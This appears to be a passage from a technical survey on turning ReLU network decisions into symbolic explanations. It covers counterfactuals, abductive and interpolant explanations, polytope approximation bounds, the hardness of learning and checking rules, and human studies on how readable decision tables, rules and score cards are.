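Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, look directly for the nearest input with a different predicted class. Their algorithm lists all the linear regions, cuts each one where the predicted class changes, and finds the closest point among the pieces that belong to another class. They prove that no other such input is closer in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The explanation is this point, called a counterfactual, rather than a list of conditions. In the one-input example, it would be −3.

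The guarantee depends on having the full list of regions, which limits PICE to small networks. Villani and colleagues tested it on financial and census data, using networks with three layers of seven units. They also tried two shortcuts. PICE (Fast) draws random points around the input and searches only the regions where those points land. PICE (Plausible) searches only regions that contain real data. The table compares these with an earlier optimisation method by Wachter and colleagues, on data about adults' incomes and Lending Club loans.

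| Method | Adult: distance | Adult: seconds | Lending Club: distance | Lending Club: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 0.064 | 63.5 | 0.015 | 41.8 |
| PICE (Fast) | 0.507 | 0.71 | 4.528 | 0.67 |
| PICE (Plausible) | 0.064 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.48 |
| Wachter's method | 0.687 | 0.28 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

PICE (Fast) did badly on the loans. Its counterfactuals were about 300 times as far from the input as the nearest ones, and Wachter's method found closer ones in less time. Villani and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that random sampling finds every region, but it depends on the volume of the smallest region, which is unknown without the full list of regions. The bound also assumes that points are spread evenly over a large box, whereas PICE (Fast) concentrates them around the input. Even with evenly spread points, 1,000 samples have a 37 per cent chance of missing a region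 that fills 0.1 per cent of the box.

PICE (Plausible) matched the exact distances on both datasets and was roughly 100 times faster. In these small networks, the nearest point where the class changes evidently tended to lie in a region that contained data, so a list of regions built from the training inputs, like OpenBox's, would have been enough.

The nearest point may not be good advice. PICE's points lie exactly on the decision boundary, and when Villani and colleagues altered them slightly, only about half of the altered points kept the new class. Moving each point a little further in the same direction raised that share to about 99 per cent. For Lending Club, the nearest points changed 64 input values on average. A version restricted to a few features changed three, but by much larger amounts, and it found no answer for 13 per cent of the inputs.

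### Fixing features and widening intervals

Another approach is to find features that are enough to guarantee the decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. In the loan example, the bank refuses an applicant with an income of $10,000 at any level of debt, so "income = $10,000" is an abductive explanation. To find one, an algorithm goes through the features in some order and frees each one if a solver confirms that the class is still guaranteed. The order can affect which explanation it finds.

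Each feature requires a separate search over the whole network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the work by searching a simplified network first and refining it when the result is inconclusive.

Abductive explanations are short but narrow. Ana was approved with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $18,000, and neither figure alone guarantees approval, so her abductive explanation repeats both. An interval explanation widens each fixed value into a range. Widening Ana's debt first gives "debt at most $20,000 and income at least $50,000". Widening her income first gives "income at least $46,000 and debt at most $18,000". Both are correct, but they are box rules, and neither shows that the bank compares her income with twice her debt.

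### Explanations from a contradiction

Labbaf and colleagues obtain slanted inequalities from a single question to a solver. They write two formulas:

- A: the input has exactly these values.
- B: the network gives this input a different class.

The formulas A and B contradict each other because the network does not give the input any other class. A solver can prove the contradiction, usually without relying on the input's exact values. A Craig interpolant captures what the proof depends on. It is a formula I such that A implies I, I contradicts B, and I uses only variables that appear in both A and B.

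The only variables the two formulas share are the input features. The first property means that the original input satisfies I, and the second means that no input satisfying I gets a different class. The interpolant I is therefore a sufficient condition for the class, and it usually covers much more than the original input. Labbaf and colleagues call it a space explanation.

One of their examples is a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). It predicts class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is 1. We can prove that it isn't class 2 as follows:

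1. Class 2 requires h₁ < 4h₂. Since h₁ is never negative, h₂ must be positive.
2. For h₂ to be positive, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ must be below 0.
3. For this input, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ is 3.

The contradiction is in the value of x₁ + x₃ − x₂, which is 3 under A and below 0 under B. Any threshold t from 0 to 3 therefore gives a valid interpolant, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ t. Interpolation algorithms differ in where they put the threshold. For this proof, the variant that Labbaf and colleagues call "strong" uses t = 3, "mid" uses 1.5 and "weak" uses 0. (In logic, a stronger formula is one that fewer inputs satisfy.) The exact region for class 1 is 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂. The strong explanation covers 35 per cent of it, the mid one 65 per cent and the weak one 91 per cent. Even the weak one doesn't cover the whole region, because step 1 used only the fact that h₁ isn't negative, not its size.

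### How long the explanations are

Labbaf and colleagues tested five variants on their heart-attack network, which has 13 features and one layer of 50 hidden units, and on an MNIST network with one layer of 200 hidden units. They then tried to shorten the results by deleting inequalities as long as the remaining ones still contradicted B. The pruning by Woods and colleagues lacks this test, which keeps an inequality only if the guarantee depends on it. Deleting inequalities also makes the explanation cover more inputs. The table shows the average numbers of inequalities.

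| Variant | Heart attack | After exhaustive reduction | Seconds, with reduction | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 20.1 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 927.3 |
| Strong | 51.0 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 209.0 |
| Mid | 51.0 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 209.0 |
| Weak | 51.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 209.0 |
| Weaker | 198.2 | 25.9 | 7.1 | 67,330.6 |

Without reduction, every variant took 0.04 seconds or less on the heart-attack network and about 10 seconds on MNIST. The "stronger" variant is of little use because it left every feature fixed at its original value.

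The figures of 51 and 209 equal n + K − 1, since one network has 50 units and one rival class, and the other has 200 units and nine rival classes. A third network, with 40 hidden units and seven classes, also fits the pattern, with averages close to 46. The solver's proofs seem to deal with each unit and each rival class once, so a typical interpolant is as long as the unpruned list for the input's linear region.

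Reduction removes most of this length from the heart-attack explanations. The strong variant falls from 51 inequalities to 3.8, though each can still combine all 13 features. The result is irreducible, meaning that no single inequality can be removed, but deleting inequalities in a different order might have produced a shorter list. Reduction is also about 400 times slower than computing the interpolant. On MNIST, it exceeded the two-hour limit for 50 images with every variant that had freed any features, so those explanations still have 209 or more inequalities.

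Labbaf and colleagues also computed abductive and interval explanations for the heart-attack network. In the next table, a feature counts as freed if the explanation no longer fixes it at a single value.

| Explanation | Features freed | Inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant (weak) | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

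The interpolant is the fastest to compute and lets every feature vary, but it is more than five times as long as the interval explanation. Labbaf and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more general. Their plots support this, but the plots are projections onto two features, which make a 13-dimensional shape look larger than it is. When they checked for containment, they consistently found that neither kind of explanation contained the other. Combining the two methods, by using an interval explanation as formula A, gave an interpolant that was strictly larger than the interval explanation, with 63.5 inequalities on average, in 2.5 seconds.

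A user who cares about only two features can hold the rest at their original values and interpolate over those two. After exhaustive reduction, such explanations of the heart-attack network had 9.4 inequalities on average and took 2.5 seconds to compute. They can follow a slanted decision boundary closely, but they apply only to people who match the original patient on the fixed features that remain in the formula.

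### Deeper networks

The cost of interpolation depends heavily on depth. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, report that the original method never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. They speed it up by using the input's activation pattern in one of three ways:

- Guiding: the solver tries each unit's state at the input first, but can still consider the other state.
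- Fixing: the solver assumes that every unit keeps its state, and the explanation includes the on/off conditions that make this true.
- Hybrid: the solver fixes only the units whose state is the same at a nearby input of another class, and guides the rest.

They tested the three methods on networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units for images and up to eight for medical data. Fixing was the fastest on medical data and traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR10, where the hybrid did better. VeriX, a tool that frees features one at a time, was slightly faster than all three on the heart-attack networks but much slower on images, which have many more features.

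Explanations with every unit fixed cannot extend beyond the input's linear region, because they include the region's inequalities. They are therefore never wider than the polytope that Woods and colleagues compute, which contains every input in the region that gets the class. Guided explanations are not confined to the region, but in tests of the strong variant on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every guided explanation lay inside the fixed one for the same input. In the same tests, 98 per cent of the guided explanations were equivalent to those of the original method.

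In these tests, the polytope of Woods and colleagues was therefore at least as wide as anything that guided interpolation found. Computing it takes one run of the network and some matrix multiplication. Kolárik and colleagues compare their explanations with VeriX's but not with this polytope, which would have been a stronger baseline. With weaker variants, usually neither explanation contained the other, so interpolation may be worth the extra computation when it reaches into neighbouring regions. However, its formulas can take up hundreds of megabytes each, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX.

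### From single decisions to a whole class

Each of these explanations is a sufficient condition for the class, so joining several with OR gives another sufficient condition. If each explanation is a polytope, the result is a union of polytopes that lies inside the class's region. We can build such a union by explaining one input, then repeatedly explaining another input of the class that isn't covered yet. In the strip network, explaining (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 2) with the first algorithm of Woods and colleagues covers the whole "yes" region except the line x₁ = x₂, which has its own activation pattern.

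When every input in the dataset has an explanation, the union of the polytopes covers the data but not necessarily the whole region. A solver can then search for inputs of the class that lie outside all the polytopes, and we can explain each one it finds until none is left. With the polytopes of Woods and colleagues, this loop must end because each round uses up one activation pattern, but it ends with the exact list, which can be far too long to compute. With interpolants, the loop may never end, because the "stronger" variant can return a single point each time and a finite number of points can't fill a region.

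The two approaches leave different parts of the input space uncovered. The polytopes of Woods and colleagues extend to the decision boundary in every linear region that contains a chosen input, but they leave out the other regions. Interpolants can cross between linear regions but may stop short of the boundary. In the three-input example, the weak explanation of (1, 1, 3) is x₁ + x₃ ≥ x₂, and a weak interpolant for the class 2 input (0, 4, 0) is 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂. Together these cover all but 7.8 per cent of the input space.

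Labbaf and colleagues point out that such a gap is informative because the decision boundary must lie within it. Here, every input in the gap belongs to class 1, but we can't tell this from the two explanations alone.

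## How many polytopes does a given accuracy need?

The number of polytopes depends on the shape of the region, the number of features and how we measure accuracy. Even a triangle and a disc, which are simple enough to work out by hand, give very different results.

### Straight and curved edges

Take a right triangle with two sides of length 1 along the axes, so that its third side lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. One polytope with three inequalities describes it exactly. Now suppose we may use only k boxes, all inside the triangle. We lose nothing by stretching each box back to the corner at the origin and outwards until its opposite corner touches the slanted side. The boxes then form a staircase, and the uncovered area consists of k + 1 small right triangles along the slanted side. Their widths add up to 1, and the uncovered area is half the sum of the squared widths. That sum is smallest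 when every width is 1/(k + 1), which leaves 1/(2(k + 1)) of an area of ½ uncovered. The boxes therefore cover at most

k/(k + 1)

of the triangle. A coverage of 90 per cent takes 9 boxes, and 99 per cent takes 99.

A disc has no flat sides, so no polytope matches it exactly. Lines from the centre of a disc of radius 1 cut an inscribed regular polygon with m sides into m triangles, each with an area of ½ sin(2π/m). Dividing their total by the disc's area, π, gives the coverage:

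(m/2π) · sin(2π/m)

A regular polygon with m sides inscribed in a disc covers 83 per cent of the disc's area for m = 6, 95 per cent for m = 12 and 99 per cent for m = 24. The uncovered share is about 6.6/m². Covering 99.9 per cent takes 82 sides, whereas covering the same share of the triangle takes 999 boxes.

Approximating the disc takes only one polytope with many faces, but approximating the region outside it takes many polytopes. A line can separate the disc from any convex set outside it, so k polytopes cover no more of the outside region than k halfspaces do. At best, those halfspaces leave a k-sided polygon around the disc uncovered. If one class fills the disc and the other surrounds it, each extra face used to describe the inner class therefore corresponds to an extra polytope for the outer class.

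### More features

Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, explains how the number of faces grows with the number of features, d. The boundary of a d-dimensional body has d − 1 dimensions, so if N faces share it, each covers a patch about N^(−1/(d−1)) wide. A smooth boundary bends away from a flat face by an amount proportional to the square of the patch's width. The gap is therefore about N^(−2/(d−1)). Setting the gap equal to ε and solving for N gives

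N ≈ ε^(−(d−1)/2)

Dudley proved in 1974 that this many faces, times a constant that depends on d and the size of the body, are enough to approximate any convex body, smooth or not. The approximating polytope contains the body, and every point of the polytope is within ε of the body. *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) gives a self-contained proof. *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (2023) notes that this number of faces is optimal for a ball, up to a constant factor.

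Ignoring constants, the formula with ε = 0.01 gives 10 faces for two features, 100 for three and 10¹² for the 13 features of the heart-attack network. Boxes do worse even on a flat slanted boundary, which they have to approximate with a staircase. With steps of size ε, that takes about ε^(−(d−1)) boxes for d features, or 10²⁴ for 13.

The constants also affect how many faces are needed. Using sharp formulas by Gruber that Hoehner quotes, we calculate that a polytope around a ball needs 19 faces in two dimensions and about 300 in three to have only 1 per cent more volume than the ball. For polytopes inside a convex body, *Dual volume approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2026) proves that the missing share of the volume is at most a constant times d·N^(−2/(d−1)), where N is now the number of corners. The bound applies only once N reaches (Cd)^((d−1)/2) for some constant C, which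 for 13 features would be 4.8 million corners even if C were 1.

Part of this length comes from requiring the polygon to lie inside the circle, which guarantees that it includes no point wrongly. A polygon that may cross the circle can balance points wrongly included against points left out. By the formulas in Hoehner's survey, an inscribed polygon needs about 1.6 times as many sides as one that may cross to get the same total area wrong. In d dimensions, allowing the polytope to cross the boundary reduces the error by at least a factor proportional to d, but the exponent stays the same.

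A trained network can need far fewer faces than these rates suggest. A ReLU network's decision regions have only flat faces, so the number needed stops growing once the description is exact. The rate also depends on how many directions the boundary curves in, which is at most d − 1. If a class depends on only two of 13 features, its boundary curves in at most one direction, so the two-dimensional rate applies.

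### Counts for trained networks

Zhang and colleagues measured how many polytopes PREMAP needs for three controllers. Cartpole, which balances a pole on a moving cart, has four inputs. Lunarlander, which lands a spacecraft, and Dubinsrejoin, which guides an aircraft back to its leader, have eight inputs each. They widened the range of one input in two steps and kept the target coverage at 0.75 from below and 1.25 from above.

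| Controller | Hidden units | Under-approximation: narrow, middle, wide range | Over-approximation: narrow, middle, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 × 64 | 25, 42, 66 | 1, 8, 22 |
| Lunarlander | 2 × 64 | 18, 67, 97 | 1, 23, 90 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 × 256 | 211, 409, 677 | 20, 23, 43 |

Zhang and colleagues widened the range of only one input, and they describe the resulting growth in the number of polytopes in the under-approximations as roughly linear. For Cartpole, doubling the range took 2.6 times as many polytopes. For Dubinsrejoin, tripling it took 3.2 times as many. If every input had the same effect, doubling all eight ranges would multiply the count by about 2⁸, or 256.

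The over-approximations use fewer polytopes partly because their target is easier to meet. If a class fills at least 80 per cent of the input box, the whole box has a coverage of at most 1.25, so one polytope is enough, and under-approximations have no similar shortcut.

Higher coverage targets require more polytopes. For Cartpole, the number of polytopes rises roughly in line with the target, while for Dubinsrejoin it rises steeply as the target approaches 1.

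All these counts are upper limits, because a better algorithm might find a shorter description. In a separate test on a narrow range of Dubinsrejoin inputs, PREMAP used 226 polytopes to cover 75 per cent of the region when it split on ReLUs, but only two to cover 94.5 per cent when it split on inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PREMAP on an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 units. The input region contained every image that differed from one digit by at most a fixed amount per pixel, and PREMAP described the part that the network classified correctly. The table compares the results with and without Lagrangian optimisation, which adjusts the β coefficients described earlier.

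| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes, with | Coverage, with | Polytopes, without | Coverage, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 40 | 0.756 | 247 | 0.752 |
| 0.08 | 290 | 0.751 | 522 | 0.751 |
| 0.09 | 563 | 0.751 | 733 | 0.165 |

The number of polytopes needed rises even more abruptly when a few pixels can take any value. For a 3 × 3 patch at the centre of the image, one polytope covered the whole region. For a 4 × 4 patch, 678 polytopes covered only 43 per cent of it. A similar jump occurred in the corner at a larger patch size, probably because those pixels have less influence on the classifier's answer. Seven polytopes covered 86 per cent of the region for a 7 × 7 patch, but 954 covered only 21 per cent for an 8 × 7 patch.

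### Why volume misleads in many dimensions

A coverage of 0.75 has a clear meaning with two features, but not with 784. A cube with sides of 0.9 inside a cube with sides of 1 spans 90 per cent of the range of every feature. With two features, it fills 81 per cent of the larger cube's volume. With 784, it fills a fraction of 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶. To fill 90 per cent, its sides would have to be 0.99987 long.

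The same arithmetic applies to the MNIST results, where raising the largest change from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, which is more than 10⁵². The region for 0.06, where the network made no errors that PREMAP could detect, is therefore a negligible part of the region for 0.07. A description of the larger region could leave out the smaller one and still have a coverage of 0.756, so that figure doesn't show whether the description covers small changes to the image.

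A region can also cover almost all of the input space yet miss nearly all the real data. If we draw every pixel at random between 0 and 1, the image's average brightness is almost always close to 0.5. The halfspace "average brightness at least 0.4" therefore contains more than 99.9999 per cent of the cube of possible images. MNIST digits are mostly black, with an average brightness of about 0.13, so this halfspace leaves out nearly all of them.

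Measuring fidelity on real inputs avoids this problem. For example, in Chu and colleagues' network for boots and bags, the linear classifier for a single polytope would agree with the network on at least 99.8 per cent of the training images.

Adding features does not make fidelity harder to estimate. With 1,000 independent inputs and a fidelity of 95 per cent, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points whether there are two features or 784. However, the estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample. An attacker can search for an altered image that the description gets wrong, and may find one even when fidelity and coverage are high. Ruling this out requires a guarantee that holds for every input in a stated region.

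### When short explanations make a short list

For classifiers with two classes and yes-or-no features, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, prove a limit on the number of terms needed to describe a class that doesn't depend on the number of features. If every decision, for either class, has an abductive explanation with at most k features, then an OR of at most kᵏ terms, each with at most k conditions, describes the class exactly. The limit is 4 terms for k = 2, 27 for k = 3 and 3,125 for k = 5.

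The proof uses the fact that every explanation for "yes" must conflict with every explanation for "no" on some feature, because otherwise an input could satisfy both.

1. List the shortest possible "yes" terms, meaning those from which no condition can be dropped, and pick one "no" explanation. It has at most k conditions, and every "yes" term contradicts at least one of them.
2. Some single condition therefore appears in at least 1/k of the "yes" terms. Keep only those terms and treat the condition as fixed.
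3. Repeat the argument with the remaining conditions. After k rounds, at least 1/kᵏ of the original terms share the same k conditions.
4. A term has at most k conditions, so only one term can contain all of these. The original list therefore had at most kᵏ terms. (If the fixed conditions already guarantee "yes" at an earlier round, only one term is left and the bound holds as well.)

Some classifiers need all kᵏ terms, so the limit cannot be lowered. It applies only when both classes have short explanations. The parity function, which outputs "yes" if an even number of features are on, has no short explanations because changing any feature changes the output. Every explanation must include all n features, so the description needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, or 524,288 for 20 features.

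The theorem can also apply to polytopes. In a threshold network, the first-layer units act as yes-or-no features for the rest of the network. If at most k of them are enough to explain the result for every string of bits, then kᵏ polytopes, each with at most k inequalities, describe the region.

### Finding a short description

Even when a short description exists, finding it can be very hard. The simplest case is separating positive points from negative ones with a single polytope. If this is possible, p halfspaces are enough for p negative points, one for each. *Learning convex polyhedra with margin* (2018) proves that when t halfspaces would be enough, finding fewer than t·p^(1−o(1)) is NP-hard, where o(1) shrinks towards 0 as p grows. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can therefore guarantee a result much shorter than the trivial one, which uses p halfspaces. The problem is hard even when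 two halfspaces are enough and the algorithm may use any fixed number, according to *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024).

These results apply to the worst arrangement of points and assume that the number of features can grow. With two features, a line can split 1,000 points in fewer than a million ways, so a computer can list them all. Lawless and Günlük used integer programs to find useful polytopes on real datasets, though without a guarantee that they were the shortest.

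The difficulty of learning an OR of ANDs over yes-or-no features depends heavily on the form the answer must take. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, discuss formulas with three terms, which no algorithm can reliably learn from examples in polynomial time and return in the same form unless RP = NP, meaning that randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem quickly. The problem becomes easy if the answer may be a longer AND of ORs. The formula A₁ OR A₂ OR A₃ is equivalent to an AND of clauses "u or v or w", with u taken from A₁, v from A₂ and w from A₃. With n features, there are at most (2n)³ such clauses, so an algorithm can start with all of them and delete every clause that some positive example violates. The resulting formula predicts well, but few people would call it readable, since with 20 features the algorithm starts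 with 64,000 clauses.

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves that some classes of short formulas are hard to learn even when the learned classifier may take any form. The proof assumes that it is hard to tell noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from random ones. This problem is called learning with errors, and much of modern cryptography depends on its being hard. Under the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every formula with at most 2^κ terms of at most κ conditions, if κ grows even slightly faster than log log N · log log log N, where N is the number of features. The same holds for intersections of at most 2^κ halfspaces that each use at most κ features.

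The search is still feasible when each term has few conditions, because trying every term with up to κ conditions on N features takes about N^κ steps. With 100 features, there are 1.3 million terms with three conditions, which a computer can check, but about 2 × 10¹⁶ with ten. From the terms that no negative example satisfies, we can repeatedly choose the one that covers the most remaining positive examples. This standard greedy method uses at most ln(m) + 1 times the smallest possible number of terms from the list, where m is the number of positive examples. That factor is about nine for 3,000 positive examples.

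*Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm that learns an intersection of even two general halfspaces from arbitrary examples in time 2^(o(n)), where n is the number of features. The exponent is roughly √n times a power of log n. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) covers many more halfspaces, but only when the points keep some distance from the boundary. The exponent there is also about √n, apart from logarithmic factors. These are large theoretical improvements, but the running times are still exponential, and the answer can contain far more halfspaces than necessary.

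All these learners receive random examples. Someone who has the model can also query it on inputs they choose, and Alman and colleagues list such queries among the extra powers that have made the problem easier in some settings. But even with full access to the weights, the shortest description can be hard to find, because it has zero polytopes exactly when the network never predicts the class, and deciding whether that is the case can be hard.

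### Checking a description

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking whether given rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. If a rule is false, a short proof consists of the activation pattern of a counterexample and a list of the rule's inequalities that the counterexample satisfies. Linear programming can check this proof quickly. The difficulty is finding the right pattern among up to 2ⁿ for n hidden units, or showing that none exists.

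To prove hardness, Wurm turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and hidden units represent each variable, its negation and each clause. The output reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied, so the rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast method for checking rules would thus also determine whether a formula can be satisfied, a problem for which nobody knows a fast method. This rule limits each input separately, so box rules are already hard to check, and allowing slanted inequalities does not move the problem into a harder class.

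Wurm also proves that no finite list of such rules can completely determine a network's output unless the output is constant. This is consistent with the exact descriptions above because the theorem concerns numerical scores, not classes. Where a score has a slope, one can alter the network slightly without breaking any rule. In the earlier strip example, the two rules "if −1 < x₁ − x₂ < 1, then f > 0" and "otherwise f ≤ 0" determine the class of every input but not the exact value of f.

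The hardness result assumes exact arithmetic and concerns the most difficult networks of each size, so checking a particular rule may still be quick. Zhang and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, took 3.4 seconds to prove that an MNIST classifier's prediction stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 0.026. For changes of up to 0.04, the program ran for 267 seconds without reaching a result.

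## Can people read a rule made of linear inequalities?

A union of polytopes is symbolic because each inequality has an exact meaning that a solver can check. Only tests with people can support the separate claim that a person can use the inequalities to predict or question a decision. Researchers often rely on earlier literature instead. *CART-ELC* (2025) calls decision trees with slanted splits "fairly interpretable", citing a paper from 1994. By contrast, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a textbook to emphasize that slanted splits can be harder to interpret, especially when they combine many features. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that no classifier is interpretable in itself, because interpretability depends on the context, the task and the audience.

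### Experiments with people

Few experiments have included slanted conditions. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, which have slanted conditions. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports that the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, response time and confidence, and the students voted them the easiest to use.

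Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, had already proposed such tables for credit scoring. The loan model from earlier, with amounts in thousands of dollars, fits into five rows:

| Income | Debt | Income − 2 × debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 20 | any | any | refuse |
| 20 to under 40 | at most 5 | any | approve |
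| 20 to under 40 | over 5 | any | refuse |
| 40 or more | any | at least 10 | approve |
| 40 or more | any | under 10 | refuse |

Exactly one row matches each applicant, and the table covers both classes. It also contains a slanted condition, so a table and an oblique rule are not opposites. The experiment compared whole formats, which makes it hard to separate the effects of slanted conditions and layout. Tables do not always do best. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness of Expert Systems for Decision Support* compared tables, trees, three-dimensional graphs and regression weights, and people rated the trees clearly best.

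*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) provides the most detailed evidence on rule length. Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 in each who passed a practice test. The rules concerned the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't use what they already knew. Each line listed the foods or drugs recommended when an OR of ANDs over conditions such as "rainy" was true. Participants predicted a recommendation, verified one, or decided whether changing one condition would affect whether a recommendation was right. The table shows how the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly.

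| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medical | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A "concept" here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Only the two effects involving concepts were statistically significant in both settings. Naming a concept slowed people down, perhaps because they had to look up the definition on another line. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

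A quantity such as "income − 2 × debt" resembles a new concept, so these results suggest that a few unfamiliar combinations may make a rule harder to read than several extra lines would. The comparison is loose because the aliens' conditions were either true or false and required no arithmetic.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments of how plausible rules seemed, and found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. But people may find a rule plausible and still have trouble applying it.

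The closest recent test is by Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?* They started with classifiers that multiply features raised to various powers. Taking logarithms turns such a product into a weighted sum, so each classifier amounts to a single linear inequality in the logarithms of the features. They showed 36 people four versions of a loan-default model with seven features and a fraud model with four:

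- the equation itself
- a "directional rule", which lists only whether each feature should be high or low
- a score card, which gives points for each condition that holds
- a tally, which counts the conditions that hold

For every version, 92 to 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction. People seem able to read the direction of an effect even from an equation, but this question didn't require them to work out a decision. Participants rated all three simplified versions as easier than the equation. The 14 respondents from finance chose the directional rule in 57 per cent of cases, while the 20 AI researchers chose the score card or tally in 72 per cent. As worded, the directional rule gives no cut-offs, so nobody could use it to decide a borderline application.

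People may need some teaching to read even simple threshold rules. *Editable XAI* (2026) gave participants in its user study a tutorial on rules about age and working hours, followed by screening questions to check that they could read the rules.

### Making an inequality easier to read

The most direct way to make such a rule easier to read is to use fewer features. Lawless and Günlük's method can minimise either the complexity of a description or the number of different features used across all its inequalities. Minimising the number of features suits someone who has to collect the data, because ten inequalities about income and debt still require only two facts about an applicant.

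One can sometimes drop a feature from a rule without losing the guarantee. Suppose a rule for approval is income − 2 × debt + 0.1 × age ≥ 10, and applicants are between 18 and 80. The age term is always at least 1.8, so anyone with income − 2 × debt ≥ 8.2 satisfies the full rule. The shorter rule is a sound under-approximation, but it leaves out some older applicants, since an 80-year-old satisfies the full rule whenever income − 2 × debt ≥ 2.

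Small whole-number weights also make a rule easier to read. A network might produce the inequality 0.4873 × income − 0.9911 × debt ≥ 5.02. Dividing by 0.4873 gives income − 2.034 × debt ≥ 10.30, which is close to income − 2 × debt ≥ 10. But someone with an income of 50.5 and a debt of 20 satisfies the rounded version and not the original. Raising the constant to 12 ensures that, for incomes up to 100, anyone who satisfies the rounded rule also satisfies the original. The integer programs described earlier avoid rounding by searching only over small whole-number weights.

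Score cards take the idea further by replacing each measurement with a yes-or-no condition. In an example by Lumadjeng and colleagues, a credit-card customer gets 5 points for high use of available credit, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for low age, and the model predicts default for anyone with at least 6. High credit use is necessary, because the other two conditions add up to only 4. The card is thus equivalent to two box rules: high credit use with short employment (8 points), or high credit use with low age (6 points).

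With more conditions, a card can be much shorter than the equivalent boxes. The loan-default card has seven conditions worth 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points, and flags anyone with at least 11 points. The same rule written as an OR of ANDs needs 11 boxes with 45 conditions in all. Five boxes combine both 5-point conditions with any one of the others. The other six combine one 5-point condition with both 2-point conditions and two of the three 1-point conditions.

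Converting measurements to yes-or-no answers can discard a lot of information. Lumadjeng and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.10 for a random one on the loan data. The seven-feature equation scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642 and the score card 0.329. They deliberately put every cut-off at the median, so a card with better cut-offs might score higher.

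Units matter because networks usually receive rescaled inputs. Suppose income has a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and debt has a mean of $15,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. If u and v are income and debt measured in standard deviations above their means, a network might contain the condition u − v ≥ −0.5, which seems to weigh the two features equally. In thousands of dollars, this is the familiar income − 2 × debt ≥ 10, which a loan officer can check against an application form.

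Some combinations are already familiar to experts. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, use logarithms to learn ratios, and their model of diabetes risk recovers an approximation of body-mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. The condition "body-mass index at least 25" becomes linear after taking logarithms:

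log(weight) − 2 × log(height) ≥ log(25)

Any doctor knows the ratio, though few people could interpret its logarithmic form. Similarly, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that a slanted split has the same form as an index that bridge managers use, with the threshold triggering maintenance.

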